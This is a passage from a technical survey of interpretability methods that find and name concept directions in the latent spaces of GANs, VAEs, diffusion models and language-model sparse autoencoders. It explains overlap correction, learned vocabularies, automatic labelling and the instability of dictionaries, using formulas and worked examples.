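In the example, this gives (1, 0). To test the formula on real networks, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions. They then compared each estimated direction with the change the concept caused. In three datasets, the difference of averages matched that change better at all 13 convolutional layers of the network, but the classifier separated the two groups better. An analyst may therefore need one vector to detect a concept and another to edit it.

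### Attributes that occur together

The difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two groups. If people with glasses are older on average, the "glasses" direction will include some ageing. Shen and colleagues measured this overlap by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The cosine was 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses. The attributes themselves had similar correlations across the generated faces. As a result, edits that made a face older also tended to make it look male.

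Their correction subtracts the shared part. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, they move along

$$n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

which is perpendicular to $n_2$. With a cosine of 0.49, a step of size 1 along the corrected age direction leaves $n_{\text{gender}} \cdot z$ unchanged and raises $n_{\text{age}} \cdot z$ by $1 - 0.49^2 = 0.76$.

The correction also changes attributions. Suppose a model's output is $h(z) = n_{\text{age}} \cdot z$, and a face has $z = 2 n_{\text{age}}$, so the output is 2. With corrected directions rescaled to length 1, the credits are:

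| Directions used | Age | Gender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both uncorrected | 2 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| Age corrected for gender | 1.52 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Gender corrected for age | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The uncorrected directions count the shared part twice. Either correction restores the right total, but one attributes some of it to gender and the other attributes none. The labels do not determine which attribute the shared part should be assigned to, so the analyst has to decide.

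Editing one attribute can change another even when their directions are perpendicular. StyleGAN, another face generator, first converts $z$ into a second latent vector. Shen and colleagues found that attributes were generally better separated in this second space, but moving along its age direction also added glasses. Subtracting the age direction's component along the glasses direction could not fix this, because the two directions were already almost perpendicular and that component was close to zero.

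*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) fits all the concept directions together and penalises overlap between them. It adds $\alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert^2$ to the usual loss, where the rows of $C$ are the directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. With 40 attributes of celebrity photographs and $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1, the directions became perpendicular and still separated images with and without each attribute. With much larger values of $\alpha$, they separated the images poorly. The effect also differed between attributes. In one network, the "pale skin" direction became better at detecting its attribute, while the "young" direction became worse.

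In a more practical test, the team added timestamps to 40% of the photographs of blond people and to only 0.5% of the others, so a hair-colour classifier learned to rely on the timestamps. They also added white boxes, more often to photographs with timestamps. Removing the ordinary "timestamp" direction from the network's activations slightly reduced its reliance on timestamps but sharply lowered accuracy on clean photographs. Removing the perpendicular version gave good accuracy on photographs both with and without timestamps.

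Some overlap between directions is legitimate. Kim and colleagues expect related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to have overlapping directions, and recommend comparing them directly by training a classifier to distinguish one from the other. Removing this overlap could remove part of what the words mean.

### Translating the whole latent vector

A single direction works for an attribute that increases or decreases, but it cannot represent a concept such as animal species, which has many values in no natural order. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, instead translate the whole hidden vector into blocks of numbers, with one block per concept. Their network $T$ computes

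$$T(z) = (\tilde z_0, \tilde z_1, \ldots, \tilde z_K)$$

where $\tilde z_1$ to $\tilde z_K$ represent the named concepts and $\tilde z_0$ holds everything else. The blocks together contain exactly as many numbers as $z$.

The names come from pairs of images that share a concept, such as two photographs of the same species. For a pair that shares concept $F$, the training objective models block $F$ of the second image as a Gaussian with mean $\sigma \tilde z_F$ and variance $1 - \sigma^2$, where $\tilde z_F$ is the block of the first image and $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\sigma = 0.9$ and a number in the shared block is 2 for the first image, the corresponding number for the second has mean 1.8 and standard deviation of about 0.44. Numbers in the other blocks of the second image have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the first image contains, because those blocks follow a standard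 Gaussian. Training adjusts $T$ to make the observed pairs as probable as possible, which moves what the images in each pair have in common into block $F$.

$T$ is invertible, so each translated vector corresponds to exactly one original vector. An edit can therefore go back into the model:

1. Translate $z$ into blocks.
2. Replace one block, for example with the "species" block of another image.
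3. Apply $T^{-1}$ to get a new hidden vector.
4. Run the rest of the original model on that vector.

If nothing is edited, $T^{-1}$ returns the original $z$, so the model performs as it did before. A one-way translation, like the one in *Latent SHAP*, can describe a hidden vector in human terms, but it gives no unique way to convert an edited description back into a hidden vector. Invertibility also helps in training because it allows an exact probability calculation. This calculation includes a term for how much $T$ stretches or shrinks the space, and that term stops $T$ from making every pair look similar by shrinking all vectors to zero.

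In a test on animal faces, the team combined the species block of one image with the remaining block of another. The decoded animal had the species of the first image and the gaze direction of the second. They also examined a classifier that recognised coloured digits with about 97% accuracy. Random changes to the digit block altered its predictions, but changes to the colour block had almost no effect, so an engineer can conclude that the classifier largely ignores colour.

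The standard attribution formulas also work on the blocks, because the output is a function of the translated vector, $h(T^{-1}(\tilde z))$. In one autoencoder, colour took up 19 of the 64 numbers. An analyst can add up the integrated gradients of those 19 to get the credit for colour as a whole, without finding a meaning for each number. Rotating the numbers within the block doesn't change this total, so the rotation problem doesn't affect the credit given to a whole concept.

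The method needs many suitable pairs, which are often hard to find. Esser and colleagues showed that a user can instead draw two sketches, such as one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer algorithm then redraws each training image in both styles, which creates pairs that differ in roundness.

The assumption that the blocks are independent is harder to defend, because many human concepts are correlated. In a version trained without pairs, the team computed a "beard" direction in the translated space from the average difference between faces with and without beards. Moving along this direction also changed the apparent gender in three of the four faces they show, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs. An invertible translation preserves all the information in $z$ but does not ensure that the concepts are separated.

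### Asking people what changed

All these methods require someone to choose the concepts in advance, so the dictionary cannot contain a concept that nobody thought to look for. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) instead generated directions first, asked people to describe their effects, and then worked out a direction for each word in the descriptions.

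They studied BigGAN, a generator trained on 365 types of scene, which takes a latent vector $z$ and a scene class $y$. A random direction tends to change many things in the picture at once. To get more specific changes, the team searched for directions that leave a chosen layer of the generator nearly unchanged. If $G_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$, they started from random directions $d$ and adjusted them to minimise

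$$\lVert G_\ell(z + d, y) - G_\ell(z, y) \rVert^2$$

while keeping the length of $d$ at 1. Later layers control finer details, so holding different layers steady produces different kinds of change. The team also made directions for different layers perpendicular to one another, which added variety.

They found 20 directions for each of 64 latent vectors, or 1,280 in total. For each direction, they generated pictures before and after a step of size 6 in each of four scene classes: cottage, kitchen, lake and medina (an outdoor marketplace). Online workers then described the main changes in their own words, which gave 5,120 descriptions. One worker wrote that a scene had gained snow and an electric blue sky with eerie dark clouds.

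Software reduced the descriptions to lists of words and assigned phrases such as "less green" to the opposite direction. The lists contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once and only 122 appeared in all four scene classes.

The team checked whether this search was worthwhile by collecting ten descriptions for each of 600 directions of three kinds. People used 3,156 different words for the layer-selective directions, 2,975 for directions from principal component analysis and 2,316 for random ones. Different people's descriptions of the same layer-selective direction were also slightly more similar in meaning.

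### One direction per word

Most descriptions contain several words, so the team had to separate their effects. They assumed that meanings add up, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". This turns the problem into a regression. The matrix $W$ has a row for each description and a column for each word, with a 1 where the description contains the word and a 0 elsewhere. The rows of $D$ are the directions that people described, and the rows of $E$ are the unknown directions for the words. Ridge regression chooses $E$ to make $WE$ close to $D$ while penalising large values:

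$$E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D$$

Here is a small example with two latent coordinates and three descriptions:

| Description | Direction |
|---|---|
| "snow" | (1, 0) |
| "dark" | (0, 1) |
| "snow, dark" | (0.8, 0.6) |

With $\lambda = 1$, the calculation is

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.025 \\ 0.075 & 0.525 \end{pmatrix}$$

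The first row is the direction for "snow", which lies almost along the first coordinate. The second row is the direction for "dark", which lies almost along the second coordinate. Their sum is (0.65, 0.55), which is a little shorter than the vector people described as both snowy and dark, (0.8, 0.6), because the penalty shrinks the estimates.

Schwettmann and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$, which shrinks the vectors of rare words much more than those of common ones. A word that always appears alone gets the average of its directions multiplied by $m/(m + 100)$, where $m$ is the number of descriptions containing it. The factor is about 0.05 for 5 descriptions and 0.75 for 300. This prevents a few odd descriptions from producing a large vector, but it also makes a vector's length partly reflect how often people used the word.

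The regression can separate two words only if people sometimes use one without the other. If "cold" appeared in exactly the same descriptions as "snow", their columns in $W$ would be identical and both words would get the same direction. Overlapping gene programmes cause a similar problem in cell models.

### Could other people recognise the words?

To test the dictionary, the team showed workers an original picture, a word and four edited versions. One version used the direction for that word, and the other three used directions for other words. The workers had to choose the version that matched the word, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the percentages of correct choices:

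| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New latent vectors, same scene class | 60 | 76 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| New scene classes | 37 | 39 | 43 | 37 | 39 |
| Two words combined | 40 | 44 | 51 | 41 | 44 |

The first result is good evidence that many of the directions are reusable. Workers recognised about 94% of the words more often than chance. They recognised attributes most reliably, especially colours. Among the 20 most frequent words in each class, workers were right 79% of the time for attributes, 64% for objects and 47% for geometry. In kitchens, all 15 judgements were correct for "brown" and "blue", but only 2 of 15 were correct for "wall", "table" and "angle". The team also trained linear classifiers to distinguish edits for a given word from edits for other words. These were right 73% to 80% of the time, depending on the scene class, compared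 with 50% by chance.

However, the task is only to choose the picture that best fits the word, so a "snow" direction that also removed a window could still get a perfect score. An attribution to "snow" might then be due to the missing window.

### Why the same word needs different directions

When Schwettmann and colleagues learned a word's direction in one scene class and tested it in another, people's accuracy in recognising the concept fell from 66% to 39%. They write that people still recognised it "a majority of the time", but 39% is well below half.

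Part of the drop occurs because some words do not suit the new scene. Adding "appliances" to a lake, for example, would require BigGAN to produce pictures unlike any it had learned from. Workers did better when the word appeared in the descriptions of both scene classes. Other words make sense in both scenes but require different changes. A kitchen may become brighter because it has more lamps, and a cottage because the sun is stronger. People use the same word for both changes because they judge the result, but the generator may need a different movement in its latent space for each.

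Yet some words failed even though people had used them in both classes. The team suggests that BigGAN has not fully separated concepts from scene classes. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop comes from words having flexible meanings and how much from the way the generator handles $z$ in each class. Either way, an entry such as "brighter" should name the scene class it came from. There were exceptions, such as when the team added snow to a medina even though BigGAN's training pictures of medinas contained none.

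The third test examined whether the directions for two words could be combined. The team averaged the directions for words such as "tree" and "greener", then asked workers to find the picture that showed both. Of the three wrong pictures, one showed only the first word, one only the second, and one neither. Workers chose correctly 44% of the time, which is above chance but does not establish that both changes were visible, because a worker who could see only one of the changes could narrow the choice to two pictures and be right half the time. When workers chose wrongly, they tended to pick a picture that showed one of the two words, so the combined edits usually conveyed at least part of the intended meaning.

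The addition rule is also wrong in some cases, as Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge. "Red" refers to different colours in "red hair" and "red brick", but the regression gives it one direction for both. The regression could treat "red hair" as a separate entry, but each added phrase would need enough descriptions of its own.

### Named directions in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many steps, have since overtaken GANs in image quality. Researchers have successfully applied the simpler methods, which use labelled examples and correct for overlap, to these models too. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) worked with the activations in the deepest layer of the denoising network, collected over all the steps. They used a classifier to find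 generated faces with and without an attribute, took the average difference between the two groups' activations, and applied the same correction for overlap as Shen and colleagues.

They measured side effects by using CLIP to score the images for each attribute. Before the correction, the "glasses" direction changed the score for age by 0.68 and for gender by 0.66, but the score for glasses by only 0.32. Afterwards, it changed the score for age by 0.13, for gender by 0.07 and for glasses by 0.38. However, its effect on the score for wearing a hat rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Two of the five directions they tested had their largest effect on the intended attribute before the correction, and all five did afterwards.

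Erogullari and colleagues applied their perpendicular directions to a diffusion autoencoder, which combines an encoder with a diffusion-based decoder. In their examples, the ordinary "necktie" direction also added moustaches and glasses to faces, while the perpendicular one mainly added a necktie.

Text-to-image models offer another source of labels, because users can write the concept into the prompt. In transformer-based diffusion models, *SHIFT* (2026) compares activations for pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and uses the average difference as the direction for the style. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, extract a vector for each prompt from the middle layer of Stable Diffusion, without further training on labelled examples. They found that the vector for "a pilot" was closer to the vector for a male pilot than to that for a female pilot,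 and CLIP classified under 2% of the model's pictures of pilots as female. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and CLIP classified 58% of the pictures as female.

Prompts make it easy to name a direction, but the direction still includes everything the model associates with the words. Zeng and colleagues note that a gendered prompt may also change age, style or background, so "female" can be too narrow a label for the resulting vector.

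The vocabulary method could in principle work with diffusion models too, since its regression requires only a set of directions and descriptions of their effects. But even a well-chosen word may not correspond to a single direction. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used the diffusion model FLUX.1 to generate images of five stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They started all five from the same noise and changed only the words for the stage. The activations for the middle stages did not lie on the straight line between those for the first and last stages.

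They therefore replaced the line with a curve fitted to all five stages. A single number still gives the position along the curve, but the direction of movement depends on that position. In the one-step version of FLUX.1, this reduced a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images from 47.9 to 28.6 (lower is better). When a concept follows a curve, the sensitivity $v \cdot \nabla h$ needs a different $v$ at each stage, so making hair curlier may increase a model's output for someone with straight hair and decrease it for someone whose hair is already curly.

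## Can the entries be found and named automatically?

Schwettmann and colleagues needed 5,120 written descriptions to build their vocabulary for BigGAN, and another generator would need a new set. Automating this work involves two separate tasks, finding directions that deserve an entry and naming them. Algorithms now do both with little human effort, but a second run may not produce the same dictionary.

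### Directions with large effects

PCA is an obvious way to find directions, but it is useless on the latent vectors of a GAN. Those vectors come from a standard Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. *GANSpace* (2020) therefore applies PCA further inside the generator. For StyleGAN, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many random vectors $z$ and convert each to StyleGAN's second latent vector, $w$.
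2. Compute the principal components of the $w$ vectors.
3. Move $w$ along one component and look at the generated pictures.

BigGAN has no comparable second vector, so GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of an intermediate layer, as the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains. GANSpace then finds the movement in $z$ that corresponds to each component.

The components often mix attributes. For StyleGAN2 faces, one of the largest components turned the head but also altered gender expression and identity. Applying it only to the generator's first three layers reduced these side effects and left a fairly pure head rotation. The dictionary entry must therefore record the layers as well as the direction.

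*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) introduced SeFa, a method that needs no samples. A generator usually first multiplies its latent vector by a weight matrix $A$ and adds a constant. A step of size $\alpha$ along a direction $n$ changes the result by $\alpha A n$, whatever the starting point. SeFa finds the unit directions $n$ that maximize $\lVert An \rVert^2$, which are the leading eigenvectors of $A^\top A$. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that this is almost the same as PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors.

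The linear decoder from the discussion of encoder noise makes a good example. It turns $(x, y)$ into $(4x+y,\; -3x+y,\; 5x-y)$, so

$$A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & -4 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvector is about $(0.996, -0.084)$. A step of length 1 along it moves the output by 7.1, while a perpendicular step of the same length moves it by 1.6. These two directions are also the axes that a VAE's encoder noise would select for this decoder.

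Both methods have the same weakness as those axes, because a direction with a large effect can still change several things that people would name separately. A person must also look at the pictures to write the entry. Since the directions are perpendicular, there can't be more of them than the space has dimensions.

### More directions than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that limit. It takes a vector $z$ from a trained model, which may be a latent vector or the activations of a hidden layer, and rewrites it as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

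$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W z + b), \qquad \hat z = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vectors $d_j$ are the learned directions, usually of length 1, and $s_j$ is the activation of direction $j$. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to minimise

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j$$

The second term penalizes every activation, so most of them end up at zero. A top-k SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero.

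The number of directions, $m$, is usually many times the number of dimensions. The reason is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions because few concepts occur at once. For example, if a two-dimensional space represents three concepts by the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart, no pair of axes can give each concept its own coordinate.

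An SAE with these three directions can separate the concepts if its encoder takes the dot product of $z$ with each direction and then applies a ReLU. If only the first concept is present, $z = (1, 0)$ and the products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so only the correct direction is active. If the first two concepts are both present, the correct two directions are active, but at 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel to $z = (0, 0)$ and the information is lost. The method therefore depends on concepts being rare.

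The activations also give a new way to attribute an output. For a linear output $h(z) = w \cdot z$, direction $j$ contributes $s_j (w \cdot d_j)$. The SAE's reconstruction error contributes a further $w \cdot (z - \hat z)$, which can't be attributed to any dictionary entry.

SAEs became popular for language models, and researchers have since trained them on diffusion models. Zeng and colleagues list one that works on the middle layer of the denoising network and uses gradients to select directions for reducing social bias. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) cites two medical examples, CytoSAE for images of blood cells and Mammo-SAE for breast cancer.

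Choi and Lim trained their own SAE on CLIP's activations for about 1.28 million photographs. It turned each 1,024-number vector into 32,768 activations, one per direction. They discarded directions whose activation for a whole image never exceeded 0.5, because weaker activations did not correspond to clear concepts. They also discarded those with an average activation above 0.1, which responded to too many images to mean anything specific. This left 3,103 directions for the dictionary, about 10% of the total.

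Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) question whether extra directions are necessary. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, they keep the original number of dimensions and learn a rotation. They train it by rotating each vector, keeping only its $k$ largest coordinates, rotating back and minimising the error. Like varimax, this favours axes along which most values are close to zero. They then name each axis after the nearest text in CLIP's shared space. One axis named "lure" responded most strongly to photographs of anglers and their catch. In a user study, participants preferred the resulting lists of concepts to those from a recent SAE.

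Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent mixing in such models comes from badly chosen axes rather than too few dimensions. That may be true of the most prominent concepts in a photograph. But rotating the axes cannot separate the three concepts in the plane, so its success depends on how many concepts the model represents.

### Naming a coordinate by what it changes

In a VAE, the decoder can show what a coordinate does, and software can then label the change. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, built such a tool for a driving model. Their VAE compresses each camera image into 32 coordinates, which a small network of 19 neurons uses to steer. For a given image and coordinate $z_j$, the tool works as follows:

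1. Encode the image to get $z$ and the encoder's standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
2. Decode two altered vectors, one with $z_j$ raised by $2\sigma_j$ and one with it lowered by $2\sigma_j$.
3. Subtract the second image from the first and keep the pixels above the 90th percentile of the difference.
4. Group neighbouring pixels into regions, and use a segmentation network to find the most common class in each region, such as road or car.
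5. Report the classes that account for the most regions.

The tool also passes the altered vectors to the steering network. If the steering output is 1.0 for the original vector, 1.4 after the increase and 0.8 after the decrease, the three pairwise differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average, 0.4, is the coordinate's impact score. The same experiment therefore produces both a label and an attribution, although Bairouk and colleagues illustrate the labels with examples and do not measure their accuracy. The readable design also steered less accurately, with an error of 4.67 on test data, compared with 3.22 for a version that used an ordinary image network instead of the VAE.

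The labels describe where the image changes but not how. A coordinate that bends the road and one that darkens it could both be labelled "road", though they matter differently for steering. The percentile rule also selects about a tenth of the pixels however small the difference is, so a coordinate that barely affects the decoder's output can still get a label. Requiring a minimum difference would prevent this.

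A model that can describe pictures in sentences avoids the first problem. In *Explaining Latent Representations of Generative Models with Large Multimodal Models*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed traversals to GPT-4-vision, an early multimodal model from OpenAI. They trained three kinds of VAE on three datasets, with six coordinates each. For every coordinate, they decoded 11 values from −3 to 3, put the images in a row and asked GPT-4-vision what was changing.

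A multimodal model usually produces an explanation for a coordinate even when the coordinate has no clear meaning. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked the model the same question several times and measured the average similarity between pairs of answers. If it was at least 0.7434, they kept the answer closest to the others. Otherwise they reported no clear explanation. They chose this threshold by comparing the similarity scores with human judgements of whether each row showed a clear pattern.

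The threshold accepted 94% of the rows that people found clear and none of the unclear ones. This is encouraging but rests on very few unclear rows. The published rates match a set of 54 rows, of which 49 were clear and five were unclear.

Answers can also be consistent but wrong. One coordinate changed the orientation of the walls in a scene, but GPT-4-vision attributed the change to background colour, with a similarity score of 0.82. It tended to report nonexistent colour changes and to miss changes in size, position and orientation. Later models are much better at interpreting images, which should reduce such errors.

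A more serious problem for a dictionary is that when a coordinate changed several factors at once, the model typically named only one. The entry then wrongly suggests that the coordinate changes a single factor. The answers did tend to agree less when there was more mixing, so the threshold may catch the worst cases.

### Naming a direction by the examples that activate it

SAEs for image recognition models usually have no decoder that can generate images, so Choi and Lim named their directions from existing photographs. For each of the 3,103 directions, they collected the five images that activated it most and masked the parts of each image where the direction was inactive. They then asked GPT-4o to name the concept shared by the visible parts in two or three words. Naming the whole dictionary cost about $7.

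A second multimodal model repeated the naming. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between the two models' names was 0.75 by one measure and 0.86 by another. Some pairs of names were identical, as with "curtains", while others differed in detail, as with "rooster" and "red rooster". For one direction, the two models wrote "textured" and "knitted fringe", which would lead a reader to expect quite different images. Both models saw the same five photographs, so their agreement does not show that the name fits the many images with weaker activations.

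Choi and Lim use the dictionary to study datasets. For each class of image, they separate the concepts needed to recognise the class from those that only accompany it. They compute how well CLIP matches an image with the class name, then repeat this with the concept's region hidden and with only that region visible. In photographs of albatrosses over the sea, "seabird" scored 1.05 on the combined measure and "ocean" scored 0.83, so "ocean" counted as background. They flag a background concept as a possible bias if it is unusually strong in a class. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of the pictures labelled as leatherback turtles show a beach. The calculation doesn't use the concepts' written names, so a wrong name would mislead the reader but wouldn't change which concepts are flagged.

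### Coordinates of tables

Many VAEs model tables of measurements, so there are no pictures to describe. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) instead scores each coordinate against every column of the table. Its model, bfVAE, combines the β-VAE and FactorVAE penalties and sets a target for the KL penalty, so the coordinates can carry a chosen amount of information.

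For each item, they vary one coordinate over a range, decode the results and compute the variance of each output column. Averaging over items gives a matrix with one score for each pair of coordinate and column. For small steps, the score is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\partial D_j}{\partial z_k}\right)^2 \times \text{variance of the steps}$$

where $D_j$ is column $j$ of the decoded output. As a check that does not involve the decoder, they also fit a regression that predicts each coordinate from a small number of columns.

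Retraining changes the order of the coordinates, so the team trains the model several times, usually ten, and matches coordinates between runs. The algorithm uses the KL penalty to separate informative coordinates from unused ones. It takes the run with the most informative coordinates as a reference and correlates their score profiles with those from each other run. It matches the most highly correlated pair, removes both coordinates from the list, and repeats until no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold. For example, if coordinate 1 of the reference has correlations of 0.2 and 0.9 with coordinates A and B of another run, and coordinate 2 has correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, the algorithm pairs 1 with B and then 2 with A.

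After matching, the team averages the scores to reduce the influence of any single run. But the algorithm pairs the leftover coordinates at random, so their averaged profiles may combine unrelated coordinates.

In data on white wines, one coordinate mostly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and Lang and colleagues interpreted it as the wine's acidity. Another affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide, and they related it to flavour. The name "acidity" follows almost directly from the columns, but "flavour" is a looser summary, and another reader might have chosen "sweetness and strength". Only the scoring is automatic here; people still read the matrix and choose the names.

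The matrix also shows when giving each coordinate its own name would be misleading. Lang and colleagues summarise it with an index that is 1 when the coordinates affect separate sets of columns and 0 when there is no useful separation. bfVAE scored about 0.9 on two synthetic datasets but only 0.08 on gene-expression data from tumours. They suggest that the tumour score is low because one gene can take part in several processes.

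### Starting from the words

An algorithm can start with words and find a direction for them, instead of finding a direction and then searching for its name. Zeng and colleagues do this in SCALEX with their prompt vectors, which avoids the manual inspection that several earlier methods for diffusion models require.

Ordinary diffusion models make this difficult because their middle-layer activations are noisy and change at each denoising step. Zeng and colleagues add a small trained component that lets the model predict the finished image in one step, and record the activations at that point. They can then rank many descriptions by their distance to a few concepts. A prompt for a black-and-white photograph may be far from every concept, so the algorithm subtracts a description's average distance to all the concepts before ranking it. Among gender-neutral descriptions of hair, a bald head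 with a groomed beard was much closer to "man", and shoulder-length soft curls were much closer to "woman".

The method can also find groups that nobody specified. Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for the captions of 24,700 food photographs and grouped them with a clustering algorithm. A language model can then summarise the captions in each group. Some groups contained particular dishes, but one consisted of food on square plates and another of food on rectangular plates. Zeng and colleagues infer that the diffusion model gives a lot of weight to the shape of the plate. However, because the vectors come from captions, the method can only find properties that people mentioned in them.

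Wording also affects the results. The team measured gender associations for a list of professions, then replaced "male" and "female" with other phrases. The scores from "man" and "woman" had a correlation of 0.92 with the original scores, but those from titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." had a correlation of only 0.72.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, build the vocabulary into the training of an SAE for language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and start by converting each token $v$ into a vector $e_v$. The hidden activations in later layers have the same number of dimensions, so directions in them can be compared with the token vectors. VASAE trains a top-k SAE with the loss

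$$\text{reconstruction error} \;-\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_v \cos(d_j, e_v)$$

The second term rewards each direction for being close to some token vector. After training, the nearest token becomes the direction's name.

In every layer of the language model GPT-2-small except the last, 89% to 94% of the directions had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a token vector. No direction in an ordinary SAE reached that level, and most had cosines of 0.1 to 0.2. Both kinds of SAE reconstructed 96.5% of the variance on average. Forcing every direction to equal a token vector exactly made reconstruction fail badly. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of the directions in the first layer reached the 0.8 threshold, but the last layer showed little alignment.

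These percentages may overstate how well the naming works. They include every direction in the dictionary, even any that the SAE rarely activates. Training can pull such a direction onto a token without harming the reconstruction. Many directions also share names. In the first layer of Llama, 119,016 well-aligned directions had only 77,371 different names.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a token name "is not a feature explanation". A direction named "Street" is near the vector for that word, which suggests what to look for. Testing whether the direction carries information about places requires examining the texts that activate it. Testing whether the model uses it in a calculation requires disabling it and tracing the effects on later layers. Testing whether it can be used to control the output requires changing it and checking whether the text changes as predicted.

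### The dictionary is itself a latent variable model

An SAE is a latent variable model, because it explains observed vectors through unobserved activations, which a decoder turns back into vectors. Its directions are therefore open to the same doubt as the coordinates they are supposed to explain. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *DB-KSVD* that without a limit on the number of active directions, infinitely many dictionaries fit the data equally well. Sparsity narrows the choice, but does it leave only one dictionary?

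In practice, SAEs trained on the same data do not reliably find the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 directions for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs. An attribution to a randomly chosen direction would thus probably refer to a direction that another run had not found.

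The entries found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) inserted directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar directions already there. Others improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller dictionary had missed something.

However, a larger dictionary is not simply more complete. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a direction for "Einstein" broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

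The sparsity penalty helps explain why such combinations arise. Suppose "red" and "car" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a red car activates each with a strength of 1. The activations add up to 2. A single "red car" direction halfway between them can represent the same vector with an activation of 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about 30%. An SAE with spare directions can therefore reduce its penalty by adding "red car" to the dictionary, even if the network it describes treats colour and object separately. In a top-k SAE, the combined direction takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two. Choi and Lim's dictionary contains separate entries for commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets, so someone who wants the credit for "aircraft" would have to find them all and add up their credit.

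Because of this instability, Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to break up a vector, not as a list of the features that a network truly uses. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task. Choi and Lim's results give this view some support. They trained four SAEs with different seeds and, for each labelled attribute, such as a texture or an emotion, selected the direction that best predicted it. The average accuracy score was 0.72, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 between seeds. So each SAE had directions that predicted these attributes about equally well, even if the dictionaries differed elsewhere. But Choi and Lim used labels to select the directions, and an analyst looking for unknown concepts has no labels.

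Other researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the penalty on activations varied less between seeds than top-k SAEs did at the same sparsity. In 2025, Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE, which requires each direction to be a weighted average of real data points and so leaves fewer possible solutions. VASAE's token vectors might have a similar effect, but Zhang and colleagues report variation between layers, not seeds.

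Theory gives some idea of when a unique answer is possible. Valentin and colleagues draw on older results about sparse models. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap $|d_i \cdot d_j|$ between any two directions of length 1. If the dictionary is known, standard algorithms are guaranteed to recover the activations of a vector built from $k$ directions when

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

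In the example with three concepts in a plane, $\mu = 0.5$, so the guarantee covers only one active concept at a time. This matches the calculation above, in which the SAE recovered a single concept exactly but got the strengths wrong when two were active.

High-dimensional spaces allow more active directions, because many directions can be nearly perpendicular. With $d$ dimensions and a much larger dictionary, the smallest possible $\mu$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. GPT-2-small has 768 dimensions, so the limit is 14 active directions at best, and the VASAE experiments used 32. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery beyond the limit may still be possible but is not guaranteed.

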